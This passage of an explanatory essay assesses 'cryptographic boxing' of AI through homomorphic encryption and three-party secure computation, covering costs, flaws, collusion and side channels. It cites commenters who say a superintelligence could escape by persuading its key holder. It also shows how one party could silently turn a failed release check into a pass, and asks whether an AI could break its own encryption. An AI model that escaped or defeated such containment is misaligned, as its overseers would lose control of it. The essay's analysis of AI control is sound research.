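One attack requires the same message encrypted under many different public keys. Each copy gives a set of linear equations in the same unknowns, and with enough copies the attacker can solve them. Trask suggested sending a network to a company for training, then re-encrypting it under a new key for the next company. If the owner instead sent the same network to many companies at once, an eavesdropper who collected enough copies could recover it.

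Another attack recovers the secret key by getting its holder to decrypt ciphertexts the attacker has chosen. The attacker submits a list of zeros with the number w in one position, and the decrypted answer is a column of the key. In Trask's code the secret part of the key has only one column, so a single decryption would reveal all of it. A dishonest operator of the computer running the network could return this ciphertext in place of a prediction and read the key from the decrypted result if the owner published it.

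The remaining attack recovers a message from encryptions of that message with known numbers added to it. Bogos and colleagues implemented all three attacks. Their description of the scheme also shows a more basic weakness. Encryption involves no randomness once the public key is fixed, so the scheme fails the guessing game that defines secure encryption.

Trask's printed code is weaker still. Its public key contains random numbers and the negated products of those numbers with the secret ones, plus noise to hide the secret. If the random number is 4 and the secret is 7, the product appears as −28 before noise is added. Real noise might change it to −27 or −30, and it is hard to find many secret numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong. But the code picks a fraction between 0 and 1 as the noise and then drops everything after the decimal point, so the noise is always 0 and anyone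 with the public key can recover the secret by dividing 28 by 4.

These flaws are in the scheme and the code. Trask wrote that the idea would work with any scheme that can add and multiply. With a secure scheme, his first claim holds for a finished network, but a thief who copied the network he built could have read it.

### Who reads the predictions

Trask's second claim was that a human could choose to decrypt only individual predictions, which he thought "seems safer" than unlocking the AI itself. A LessWrong commenter replied that a superintelligence could probably still escape, either by convincing the key holder to let it out or by some unforeseen indirect means. The commenter was right, because Trask's key holder reads whatever he decrypts, whereas Christiano at least had a release check between the AI and the reader. Another commenter added that the main worry is an AI pursuing goals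 its makers didn't intend, and hiding its outputs doesn't change those goals.

Trask's network learned from readable reviews, and a homomorphic computation gives the same result as the ordinary one, but in encrypted form. A superintelligence trained this way on the internet would know as much about the world as an unencrypted copy, though people couldn't understand its answers until someone decrypted them. Trask's statement that the whole outside world is also encrypted from the AI's perspective is therefore misleading.

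### Encrypting a transformer

Language models are much larger and more complicated than Trask's network. Llama 3 8B splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists pass through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step updates each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately. Engineers call this design a transformer.

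Most of the work is multiplying these lists by matrices of weights. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a CKKS ciphertext uses 16,384 slots, enough for four Llama tokens. The server can multiply all the slots at once, but only by the numbers in the same positions. A matrix product also requires adding numbers from different slots, so the server has to rotate the ciphertext, which shifts every number by the same number of slots.

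If four slots contain 3, 1, 4 and 2, and their weights are 2, 5, 1 and 3, multiplying gives 6, 5, 4 and 6. The server rotates a copy of these products by two places and adds it to the original, which gives 10, 11, 10 and 11. It then rotates a copy of these sums by one place and adds again, so every slot contains the total, 21. Adding four numbers this way takes two rotations, and adding 4,096 takes twelve.

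Rotations are typically among the slowest homomorphic operations (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, *Meeting in the Middle*, 2026), so speed depends heavily on how the numbers are arranged in the slots. When Fan and colleagues applied an earlier arrangement called THOR to Llama, the matrix products with the weights took 41.37 seconds in the first layer. The server spent 30.33 seconds of that converting readable weights into the form that CKKS needs. A new arrangement let it reuse each converted piece for several ciphertexts, which reduced the total to 5.32 seconds.

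### Replacing softmax and other functions

CKKS can add and multiply but can't divide, take square roots or calculate exponentials. A transformer needs all three, so engineers approximate them with polynomials, as Trask did with the sigmoid. A polynomial approximation is accurate only over a limited range of inputs, and a wider range requires a higher-degree polynomial, which takes more multiplications.

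A few numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest, and they would force the server to use a wide range for all of them. Fan and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each list of numbers by a rotation matrix, which spreads a large value over many positions. They build this step into the weights beforehand, so it adds nothing to the encrypted computation. They then run sample text through the model to find the smallest and largest inputs to each function, and widen that range by a factor of 1.2.

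An unusual prompt could still produce a number outside the range, where the polynomial may be badly wrong, as Trask's substitute was at x = 4. For a safety case, this means an encrypted model might behave differently from the one its developers tested, and the people running it couldn't see the numbers that caused the difference.

Softmax is the hardest function to replace. Attention uses it to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Fan and colleagues use a method based on the identity

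softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

For the scores 0 and 1, softmax gives 0.269 and 0.731. Squaring these gives 0.072 and 0.534, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.119 and 0.881, which is the softmax of 0 and 2. So the server halves the scores until a simple polynomial can approximate the exponential, then squares and rescales the results the same number of times to undo the halving. Each round needs a bootstrap and another polynomial for the rescaling.

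The substitutes don't have to be very precise. Fan and colleagues added random errors to an unencrypted Llama to find out how much error would make its predictions worse. This let them reduce the combined degree of one function's polynomials across all 32 layers from 2,048 to 736. In *Cerium* (2025), an encrypted version of BERT, an older language model, scored 69.3% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same as the unencrypted version.

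### Writing an answer under encryption

Each layer uses up levels, so the server has to bootstrap repeatedly. Kanpak and Unat's rule is to check each ciphertext before a stage and bootstrap it if it has too few levels for that stage. The server performs the same operations whatever the hidden values are, so the whole bootstrapping schedule is known before the run starts.

A language model writes one token at a time and feeds each token back in before choosing the next. Most encrypted systems stop after a single pass. *Cerium* measures only the time to the first token. *Cachemir* (2026) can continue an existing text efficiently, but Kanpak and Unat point out that its tokens come from outside the encrypted computation. A key holder could decrypt each prediction, pick the token and send it back encrypted. Generating 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, would keep him online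 for 4.72 hours and save the server only 2.2% of its time. He would also see every token as it appeared, before a release check could examine the complete answer.

Kanpak and Unat therefore select the token under encryption. The server computes an encrypted list that has a 1 at the selected token's position and 0 everywhere else, then multiplies it by the table of all possible tokens. It has to process the entire table because the position of the 1 is encrypted.

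Their system sometimes picks the second-highest-scoring token when the top two have nearly equal scores. They ran it with random weights, which take as long to run as trained ones, so their results don't measure the quality of the writing.

### Measured speeds

The following figures all come from systems that encrypt the prompt and leave the weights readable.

| System | Model | Task | Hardware | Time |
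|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Generate one token | One H100 | 544 s, measured |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Process the prompt | One H100 | 4,630 s, measured |
| Kanpak and Unat | Llama 3 8B | Generate one token | H100 | At least 1,569 s, projected |
| Kanpak and Unat | Llama 3 70B | Generate one token | Several H100s | At least 5,770 s, projected |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One pass over a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366.4 s, measured |

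The projections for the Llama models count only the time spent on bootstrapping. Where Kanpak and Unat could compare such projections with real runs, the projections were 3.5 to 27.4% too low.

Fan and colleagues' system takes 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, or 2.9 seconds per token. That rate doesn't apply to writing an answer, because the system processes the prompt tokens together, while a model has to finish each token of its answer before starting the next. If every new token took a full pass of 366.4 seconds, a 500-token answer would take 51 hours.

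*MOAI* (2026) gives another estimate for Llama 3 8B, with the time for each operation averaged over a larger run. For a one-token input, the operations it lists add up to about 24 seconds per layer, or nearly 13 minutes for 32 layers. Multiplying by the weight matrices takes about three-quarters of this time, and bootstrapping takes about 14%. In Kanpak and Unat's system, bootstrapping takes the most time, so no single improvement would speed up all of these designs.

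Suppose an unencrypted model writes a token every 20 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. If encryption makes the model 10,000 times slower, the same answer takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At Kanpak and Unat's projected minimum for Llama 3 8B, it would take nine days.

Adding processors doesn't shorten this delay much, because most steps have to wait for earlier ones. On nanoGPT, a model smaller than GPT-2 small, Kanpak and Unat reduced the time per token by only 11 to 13% by using two or four H100s instead of one. More processors would let a company answer more questions at once, but each answer would still be slow.

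### Encrypting the weights as well

The figures in the table are too optimistic for the safety arrangement because the arrangement requires encrypted weights. Trask's approach of keeping the inputs readable saves little computation, since only the first layer multiplies readable inputs by encrypted weights. The result is encrypted, so every later layer has to multiply two ciphertexts.

Encrypted weights also take up far more storage. With *Cachemir*'s settings, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of 1,763 bits. That is about 29 megabytes for at most 32,768 numbers, or roughly 880 bytes per number, compared with two bytes without encryption. The weights of Llama 3 8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 110 of the 64-gigabyte processors that Kanpak and Unat used. A developer could save space by storing the weights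 with fewer levels, but the server would then have to bootstrap sooner.

Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many separate sub-networks and only a few run for each token. Encryption would also force the server to run all of them, because it hides which ones are selected. If a model normally uses 8 experts out of 128, this part of the computation grows 16-fold, before counting the other overhead of encryption.

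### Training is harder than running a finished model

Training runs a model on an enormous amount of text, calculates how each weight contributed to the prediction errors, and changes the weights. When the weights are encrypted, every change adds noise to them, so the server has to bootstrap the weights as well as the numbers passing through the network. Trask's scheme allows only a limited number of operations in a row, and his short training run doesn't show how it would perform over a long one.

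The polynomial substitutes are also harder to use during training. Fan and colleagues chose their ranges by measuring the values in a finished model, but those values change while a model is learning. A developer would have to guess the ranges in advance or decrypt some of the values during training to adjust them.

*An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network* (2025) describes training a network entirely under encryption, but the network's weights are known and only the data is secret. No one seems to have published measurements of a language model trained under homomorphic encryption, with or without secret weights.

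If a training run normally takes three months, a 10,000-fold slowdown from encryption would stretch it to 2,500 years on the same machines, and even a hundredfold slowdown would stretch it to 25 years. A developer could train the model unencrypted and encrypt it afterwards, which takes much less computation, but a thief could then steal the weights during training, and encryption wouldn't stop the model from acting on its own during that time.

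### Faster chips and friendlier models

Much of the recent progress has come from software. Kanpak and Unat cut GPT-2 small's time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544 by skipping unnecessary work, packing several values into one bootstrap and storing earlier results. Magri and colleagues propose changing the AI models too, for example by training them with simple polynomials from the start and giving them fewer but wider layers. Their encrypted softmax ran faster than an unencrypted program on the same processor, but they timed only the softmax, without encryption, decryption or bootstrapping, and the unencrypted program didn't use the processor's parallel instructions.

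Dedicated chips might bring a larger improvement. DARPA, the American defence research agency, set up the DPRIVE programme to develop chips that would make encrypted computation only ten times slower than ordinary computation. At that speed, the illustrative 500-token answer would take 100 seconds, which many people would accept for an important question. But the factor of ten is a target, and all the timings in the table come from general-purpose graphics processors. Kanpak and Unat note that other groups have described both real and simulated accelerators.

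The choice of comparison also matters, because a chip ten times slower than an ordinary processor would still be far slower than the specialised hardware that runs unencrypted AI.

### How well the cost argument holds up

Jaworski's *FHE Can't Save Us*, first posted in August 2024 and since rewritten, puts the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and argues that this rules out cryptographic boxing for the foreseeable future. The recent measurements fit this range. If unencrypted Llama 3 8B takes 20 milliseconds to write a token, Kanpak and Unat's projection implies a slowdown of at least 78,000 times, even with the weights readable.

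Jaworski also gives a formula in which the computation required grows in proportion to 2^L, where L is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Each extra step would double the computation, and ten would multiply it by about a thousand. Noise grows roughly this way without bootstrapping, but Jaworski says the formula includes bootstrapping, which exists to prevent that growth.

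Kanpak and Unat's count shows how the cost really grows. Before their optimisations, the number of bootstraps needed for one GPT-2 small token is approximately

layers × ciphertexts × (8 × tokens so far + 61).

With 12 layers, three ciphertexts and 33 tokens, this gives 11,700 bootstraps, close to the measured 11,751. Twice as many layers would need about twice as many bootstraps, so the exponential claim is wrong. The optimised system shows the same pattern, with 436 bootstraps per token for the 6 layers of nanoGPT and 1,072 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

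Jaworski's figure of around nine seconds to multiply two encrypted 32-bit integers is also a poor guide to the speed of encrypted neural networks. Kanpak and Unat's system, which uses CKKS, bootstraps 16,384 slots in 368.4 milliseconds, which allows 13 levels of multiplication. If all the slots are in use, that comes to less than two microseconds of bootstrapping per multiplication. Jaworski's figure is for exact integers, whereas CKKS gives approximate decimals, but a neural network needs approximate decimals.

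His argument about hardware is stronger. He says that encryption inherently increases the amount of data and the number of operations, typically by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and that a faster chip can't remove this increase. *Cachemir*'s settings use 880 bytes per number, 440 times the usual size, which fits his estimate for data. Under highly optimistic assumptions, he says, the total slowdown might eventually fall to between 10 and 100 times. Even at 10, a company would need ten times as much computing power to train the same model as competitors that don't encrypt. A hardware enclave, which decrypts the weights inside the chip and computes on them normally, adds far less overhead.

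The delay matters less to someone who wants only a few answers. A laboratory might wait nine days for one answer from a boxed model if the answer was important enough. But a model the size of Llama 3 8B is unlikely to be dangerous enough to need a box, and harder questions take longer. If the model had to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, Kanpak and Unat's projected minimum would mean a wait of two and a half years.

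## A 2026 proposal to split the computation among three parties

In July 2026 Terrisse proposed building Christiano's box without homomorphic encryption. Three parties would run the AI together, and each would handle only numbers that look random. Terrisse says this is orders of magnitude faster than using homomorphic encryption. The scheme also needs no hardness assumption, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help anyone break it.

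The design uses protocols for secure multi-party computation that two groups of cryptographers discovered independently in the 1980s. One group was Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and the other was David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård. Terrisse follows the second group's version and thinks the AI safety community has neglected it.

### Sharing a secret

Suppose the AI's owner wants Alice, Bob and Charlie to calculate with the number 3 without knowing it. They work modulo 11, so numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, which makes 14 count as 3. The owner picks a random slope, say 2, and draws the line 3 + 2x. Alice gets the line's height at x = 1, Bob at x = 2 and Charlie at x = 3, so their shares are 5, 7 and 9. The secret, 3, is the height at x = 0.

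Alice learns nothing about the secret from her share, 5. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 5, or 1 with a slope of 4, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the owner picked the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how fast her computer is.

Any two parties can recover the secret, since two points determine a line. Alice and Bob would calculate 2 × 5 − 7 = 3.

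The owner now shares a second secret, 4, on the line 4 + 5x. The table shows how the parties add and multiply the two secrets.

| | Alice (x = 1) | Bob (x = 2) | Charlie (x = 3) | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret, on 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Second secret, on 4 + 5x | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Sum of the shares | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Product of the shares | 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Random parabola | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
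| Product plus random parabola | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Random line | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 minus the random line | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

To add the secrets, each party adds its own two shares, without having to send a message. The results lie on a new line that starts at 7.

Multiplying is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, and it takes three points to determine a parabola. Here the parabola is 1 + x + 10x², and the three parties' products, 1, 10 and 6, are points on it. The right answer is 1, because 3 × 4 is 12, which is 1 modulo 11. All three parties together can recover it by calculating 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 6 = −21, which is also 1 modulo 11. If Alice and Bob treated their two points as points on a line, they would get 3.

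Multiplying this parabola by another line would give a curve that takes four points to determine, and there are only three parties. They therefore have to replace the parabola with a line that hides the same number:

1. Each party picks a random number and shares it with the others twice, once on a parabola and once on a line. By adding up what they receive, the parties get shares of a random total that none of them knows. In the table this total is 6.
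2. Each party adds its share of the random parabola to its share of the product and announces the result. From 1, 8 and 6, everyone can calculate 7, which is the product plus the unknown 6.
3. Each party subtracts its share of the random line from 7. The new shares are 8, 4 and 0, which lie on the line 1 + 7x, so any two parties can again recover the product.

Someone who sees the announced 7 but doesn't know the 6 learns nothing about the product, which could still be any number. The parties can do the first step in advance, but they need the products before they can do the second, and nobody can use the result until the messages arrive. They can send the messages for many independent multiplications together, so the delay depends mainly on how many multiplications have to happen one after another.

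Addition and multiplication again provide XOR and AND, which are enough for any program. For bits, Terrisse uses a number system with four elements, because the three parties and the secret each need a different point on the line.

### Why two parties are not enough

Two parties can't determine a parabola, and no other method would remove the need for a third party. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a secret bit and want to learn the AND of their bits but nothing else. If Bob's bit is 0, the answer is 0 whatever Alice's bit is, so he must not learn anything about hers. Alice doesn't know whether his bit is 0, so she can't send him anything that depends on her bit. For the same reason, Bob can't send her anything that depends on his, so neither can start.

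XOR doesn't have this problem. Anyone who knows one bit and the XOR can work out the other bit, so Alice can just tell Bob her bit. Terrisse cites a theorem that two parties can privately compute a yes-or-no function only if it is the XOR of something Alice can calculate alone and something Bob can calculate alone.

The theorem applies when security has to hold without a hardness assumption. Two-party systems for language models avoid it with additions such as BumbleBee's homomorphic encryption and SIGMA's trusted dealer, who prepares random material for the two parties.

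### From cellular automata to language models

Terrisse tested the protocol on three cellular automata, the Game of Life and the simpler Rule 60 and Rule 110. Rule 60 uses only XOR, so the parties don't have to exchange messages. On a row of 256 cells, his Python program ran Rule 60 at about 133,000 steps a second and Rule 110, which also uses AND, at about 4,000. A Game of Life pattern took about a second per step, three times as long as without the protocol.

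A language model is a much larger computation. Rule 110 needs two ANDs per cell, so the program did about two million ANDs a second. Llama 3 8B does roughly eight billion multiplications per token, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers bit by bit takes at least 256 ANDs. At the demonstration's speed, one token would take about 12 days. The three parties were also lists in one program, so the demonstration did not include the delay of sending messages over a network.

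Systems designed for language models avoid most of this work by sharing whole numbers, as in the table. Many also use a simpler way of sharing them. To hide 7, the owner picks three random numbers that add up to 7 modulo 11, such as 4, 9 and 5, and gives each party a different pair. Each party is missing one number, which either of the other two can supply.

Terrisse is right that, for a fixed number of parties, multi-party computation increases the number of basic operations only by a constant factor, but that factor can be large. An ordinary processor can compare two numbers in one operation, whereas parties who hold only shares of them have to exchange messages. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs 18 rounds of messages per comparison, and a transformer makes many comparisons.

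PUMA, a three-party system from 2023, was the first to be tested on a model with seven billion weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives its speed as about five minutes per token. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, use a figure of 164 seconds, which excludes the time for processing the prompt. They also estimate how long PUMA and two other systems would take with larger models.

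| System | Parties | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion weights | 70 billion weights, projected | 405 billion weights, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three | 164 s | about 27 min | about 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | Two, with homomorphic encryption | 832 s | about 2.3 h | about 13 h |
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | 23–38 s, after preparation | about 115 s | about 384 s |

PUMA takes 164 seconds per token, about a tenth of the 1,569 seconds that Kanpak and Unat projected as the minimum for Llama 3 8B under homomorphic encryption. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 23 hours instead of nine days, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three months instead of two and a half years. The comparison is rough because the hardware and networks differ. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable published results.

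Three-party systems also generally hide the weights, unlike the homomorphic systems with published timings. The extra storage is manageable. Cheng and colleagues use 64-bit numbers, and a party that holds two of them for each weight needs 16 bytes per weight instead of the usual two. Llama 3 8B would therefore need 128 gigabytes per party, compared with about 7 terabytes if the weights were homomorphically encrypted.

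SIGMA is much faster in the table, which leaves out its preparation. The dealer has to generate new keys for every query, and these take up 255 to 419 gigabytes for the models SIGMA's developers tested. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduces SIGMA's time on BERT-large by about a quarter, but it also needs keys prepared in advance. A box that relies on a dealer needs one more party to be honest and secure.

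Terrisse's claimed speed-up of several orders of magnitude therefore doesn't hold for language models yet. The largest model that anyone has run in full under conventional cryptographic protection, in 2024, had 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues estimate that running a model with 70 billion weights under such protection would take 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary computation.

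Some faster systems use weaker protection. *STIP* reports a latency of 31.7 milliseconds on LLaMA2-7B, about the same as an unprotected model. The system shuffles the numbers instead of splitting them into shares, which limits leaks but doesn't rule them out. Researchers have recovered weights from other systems protected by shuffling. A company might accept that risk for customer data, but Terrisse's argument for the box requires that no information leak at all.

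### Distance between the machines

The proof assumes that no party learns anything about another party's shares except through the protocol's messages. Each machine's heat and radio signals depend on its own shares, which are random, so someone who measures the signals from one machine learns nothing about the AI. But someone who measures the signals from two machines might recover both sets of shares, and with them the AI.

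Terrisse therefore recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart. According to him, researchers have confirmed leaks at up to 87.5 metres and suspect others at hundreds of metres. He also suggests disconnecting the machines from other networks, shielding them with metal cages, jamming radio signals and putting them underground. He warns that even caged machines can leak. Distance alone wouldn't be enough either if, for example, all three machines shared a power supply and someone could measure their combined consumption.

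Even one kilometre between the machines would add little delay, though he worried that it might slow the computation too much, since light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel that far. In one test, Cheng and colleagues ran a small transformer that needed about 5,300 rounds of messages. A signal in optical fibre takes about five microseconds per kilometre, so that distance would add about 0.03 seconds to the whole run.

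The delay becomes serious when the machines are in different countries. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) uses a round trip of 70 milliseconds for long-distance links, or 35 milliseconds each way. At that speed, the messages alone would take about three minutes over 5,300 rounds. For machines on opposite sides of the Earth, Terrisse gives a delay of 0.05 seconds, but this assumes a signal travelling straight through the planet at the speed of light. A signal in a cable has to go around, which takes about 0.1 seconds, so the messages would take nearly nine minutes.

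Measurements on the smallest version of GPT-2 show a similar slowdown. The times below are for an input of 64 tokens. The long-distance link has a delay of 40 milliseconds and less than a tenth of the local network's capacity.

| System | Local network | Long-distance link |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 38 s | 358 s |
| *Mosformer*, if all parties follow the protocol | 6 s, plus 33 s of preparation | 65 s, plus 419 s of preparation |
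| *Mosformer*, if one party may cheat | 17 s, plus 55 s of preparation | 175 s, plus 678 s of preparation |

Faster processors wouldn't remove these delays, and the amount of data the parties exchange also limits speed. In PUMA, the parties exchange about 2.1 gigabytes per token for a model with seven billion weights, and a projected 21 gigabytes for one with 70 billion. Sending 21 gigabytes takes eight seconds at 20 gigabits a second and 28 minutes at 100 megabits a second. An ordinary computer produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

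An owner who only wants to prevent side channels can put the machines in three guarded buildings a few kilometres apart, with little loss of speed. But the box also requires parties who won't work together to open it, and the machines may have to be much farther apart for that.

### Parties that collude or cheat

Any two parties can combine their shares to recover the whole AI. They could do this years later if they had kept copies, and the owner might never find out. Huang and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee the parties are independent when the servers are in one place, possibly under a single provider's control, so they treat long-distance links as the normal case and local networks as an optimistic one.

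The scheme's protection against theft depends on how well the parties are separated. A thief who breaks into one site gets only random numbers, which no future breakthrough in mathematics will make readable. But if all three sites run the same software or have the same administrator, a single flaw or bribe could give a thief access to two of them. Three companies in different countries would be harder to compromise, but the delays would be long.

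Adding parties can provide more protection against collusion. With five parties and parabolas instead of lines, any two could pool their shares without learning anything. But extra parties make the computation slower. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a small neural network took 108 milliseconds with three parties and 158 with four, excluding network delay. Terrisse suggests that five parties could instead keep using lines. They could then do two multiplications in a row before having to replace the curve, which would require fewer messages, but any two of them could still recover the secret.

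The version Terrisse implemented also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. In the second step of the multiplication, Bob should announce 8. If he adds 7 and announces 4 instead (15 modulo 11), everyone calculates 8 where they should get 7, and the hidden product increases by 1. Nobody can detect this, because any three points lie on some parabola. If that multiplication produced the result of a release check, Bob could turn a 0 (fail) into a 1 (pass) without knowing what the result was.

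The protocols from the 1980s include extra steps to deal with cheating, which Terrisse left out for simplicity. Of the 62 systems for language models that Das and colleagues examined, 55 also assume that the parties follow the protocol, and only four protect against parties that don't. *Mosformer*, one of the four, protects against one cheating party but takes about three times as long to run. This protection uses keys that are secure only against attackers with limited computing time, so it needs a hardness assumption again.

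Checking a computation takes much less computing if it doesn't also have to be kept secret. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop can use a 400-billion-weight version of Llama 4 on someone else's machines and verify their work at 7 to 15 tokens a second. The data stays readable in that mode, so the method couldn't contain an AI on its own.

The connections between the parties can also reintroduce hardness assumptions. Terrisse's protocol needs private channels, because someone who intercepts enough messages could reconstruct shares. If the parties protect the channels with ordinary encryption, the secrecy of the whole box depends on that encryption. A one-time pad would avoid this, but it needs as much random key as data. At PUMA's rate, that is about 2.1 gigabytes of key for every token from a seven-billion-weight model. The only other option is to guard the cables physically, and Terrisse recommends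 a single highly secured wire between each pair of sites.

### The flawed quantum plan

Terrisse had thought once before that he had found a box with perfect secrecy. In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, he proposed using a homomorphic scheme for quantum computers that Min Liang had published in 2013. It was supposed to hide a program even from someone with unlimited computing power, while making it at most three times slower. Terrisse planned to implement the scheme and have a computer check its security proof.

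About four months later, Terrisse's *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* reported a flaw in the scheme. The scheme has an operation that flips one hidden bit only if another, called the control, is 1. Terrisse noticed that the ciphertext stayed the same whenever the hidden data stayed the same. Anyone running the program could therefore learn the control bit by comparing the ciphertext before and after the operation. The bit was 1 if the ciphertext had changed and 0 if it hadn't.

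The same problem affects whole programs. If a program returns to its starting state every two steps for one input and every three steps for another, its ciphertext repeats at the same intervals as its state, which reveals the input. Secure encryption has to be randomized, and this scheme added no fresh randomness while the program ran.

To repair it, Terrisse tried giving the key to one helper and the ciphertext to another, with each updating only its own part. For ordinary bits, he wrote a program to try every pair of updates on two-bit inputs and found that they could compute only functions built from XOR, which is the two-party limit again. For quantum computers, the repair worked for a larger set of operations, but still not for all those a general program needs.

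Liang's paper was ten years old when Terrisse adopted it, and according to a LessWrong commenter, 71 other works had cited it. Those citations evidently didn't mean anyone had checked it for this use. Terrisse wrote to Liang about the flaw but got no reply, so his criticism hasn't been independently checked either. The flaw is simple enough that a small test program could have found it, and a computer-checked proof would probably have failed there. The protocols behind the 2026 proposal are much safer in this respect, because cryptographers have studied them for almost forty years. But their proofs don't cover mistakes in a particular program or signals that leak between buildings.

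### The owner receives everything

When the computation ends, Alice, Bob and Charlie send their shares of the output to the owner, who combines them and reads the answer. None of the three learns it. As in Christiano's box, the AI can't act on the outside world during the run, but this protection ends once the owner reads the output.

The parties could apply a release check to the shares and return the answer only if it passed. They would still need the formal definition of a safe output that Christiano's proposal lacked. Terrisse doesn't claim that a superintelligence in a box would be useful. In the discussion of his 2023 plan, he said he wouldn't approve of running a superintelligence even if nobody ever decrypted its output. He wanted the box to exist in case someone ran one anyway.

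Terrisse's design protects the owner equally whether their intentions are good or bad. The owner has the readable model before splitting it and reads every result, while the parties can't see what they are helping to compute. The parties could refuse to return their shares, and threshold decryption could turn such refusals into a formal check on the owner, but the design doesn't include one.

When Terrisse reported the flaw in the quantum scheme, he raised a related danger, that someone could use an efficient box to train a superintelligence on rented computers without the cloud companies or the authorities noticing. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for this, so the danger grows as encrypted computation gets faster. He was unsure whether his research did more good than harm, and said he would stop if most people thought it did more harm.

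## The 2026 attack on HAWK and whether an AI could break its own encryption

Terrisse's box needs several parties who won't collude, so an owner who runs an AI alone has to rely on encryption that someone with a good enough idea might break. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governable AI* that cryptography can bind even an infinitely intelligent AI. Their framework uses cryptography to force an AI's commands through fixed rules, and they claim that the AI could break the cryptography only by trying every key.

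A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values. Wang and colleagues imagine that each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a 128-core processor, and that each core tests three billion keys a second. Finding the key would still take about 6 × 10^47 years on average. Their arithmetic is right, and faster computers wouldn't change the conclusion.

But this calculation covers only brute force. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI had to factor 8051. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can write it at once as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97, without a faster computer. A hardness assumption is the assumption that no such shortcut exists for a particular problem. If one does exist, an infinitely intelligent AI would find it.

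Wang and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the hardness assumptions are true. They give factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves as examples. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break the cryptography based on all three.

### A signature scheme based on a disguised grid

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a shortcut of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In May, NIST, the American standards institute, had chosen HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round of a competition for new signature schemes. HAWK was the only candidate based on lattices.

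A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK takes the simplest grid, the points with whole-number coordinates, and disguises it. In two dimensions, the secret key might be the arrows (3, 2) and (4, 3). The public key would give only their squared lengths, 13 and 25, and their dot product, 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18.

To forge signatures, an attacker has to find whole-number arrows that fit these three numbers. This is easy in two dimensions, because the only way to write 13 as a sum of two squares is 9 + 4, and the only ways to write 25 are 16 + 9 and 25 + 0. The attacker might find (2, 3) and (3, 4), which would work as well as the original key. But HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions.

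The best earlier attack repeatedly searched for the shortest arrow in a block of dimensions. With a block of β dimensions, each search takes roughly 2^(0.292β) steps. HAWK's designers calculated that an attacker would need blocks of 452 dimensions to break HAWK-512, so each search would take about 2^132 steps.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that knowing an extra symmetry of the lattice would make the scheme much easier to attack. A symmetry is a way of mapping the lattice onto itself, like turning a square grid by 90 degrees. Knowing one that the designers hadn't allowed for would halve the scheme's bits of security, but nobody knew how to find one.

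Mythos found a way to calculate a working HAWK key from the public key. HAWK's keys consist of polynomials, and replacing x with −x in a polynomial flips some of its signs, so that 3 + 2x + 5x² becomes 3 − 2x + 5x². A hidden matrix relates the secret key to its sign-flipped version. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that anyone with the public key can construct a second lattice, half the size of the original, in which this matrix is one of the shortest vectors. An attacker who finds the matrix can use it to calculate a working key.

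| Version | Block size, before and after | Estimated cost before | Proven upper limit on cost after | Heuristic estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, 129 | – | Attack run in a few hours | – |
| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 2^147 |

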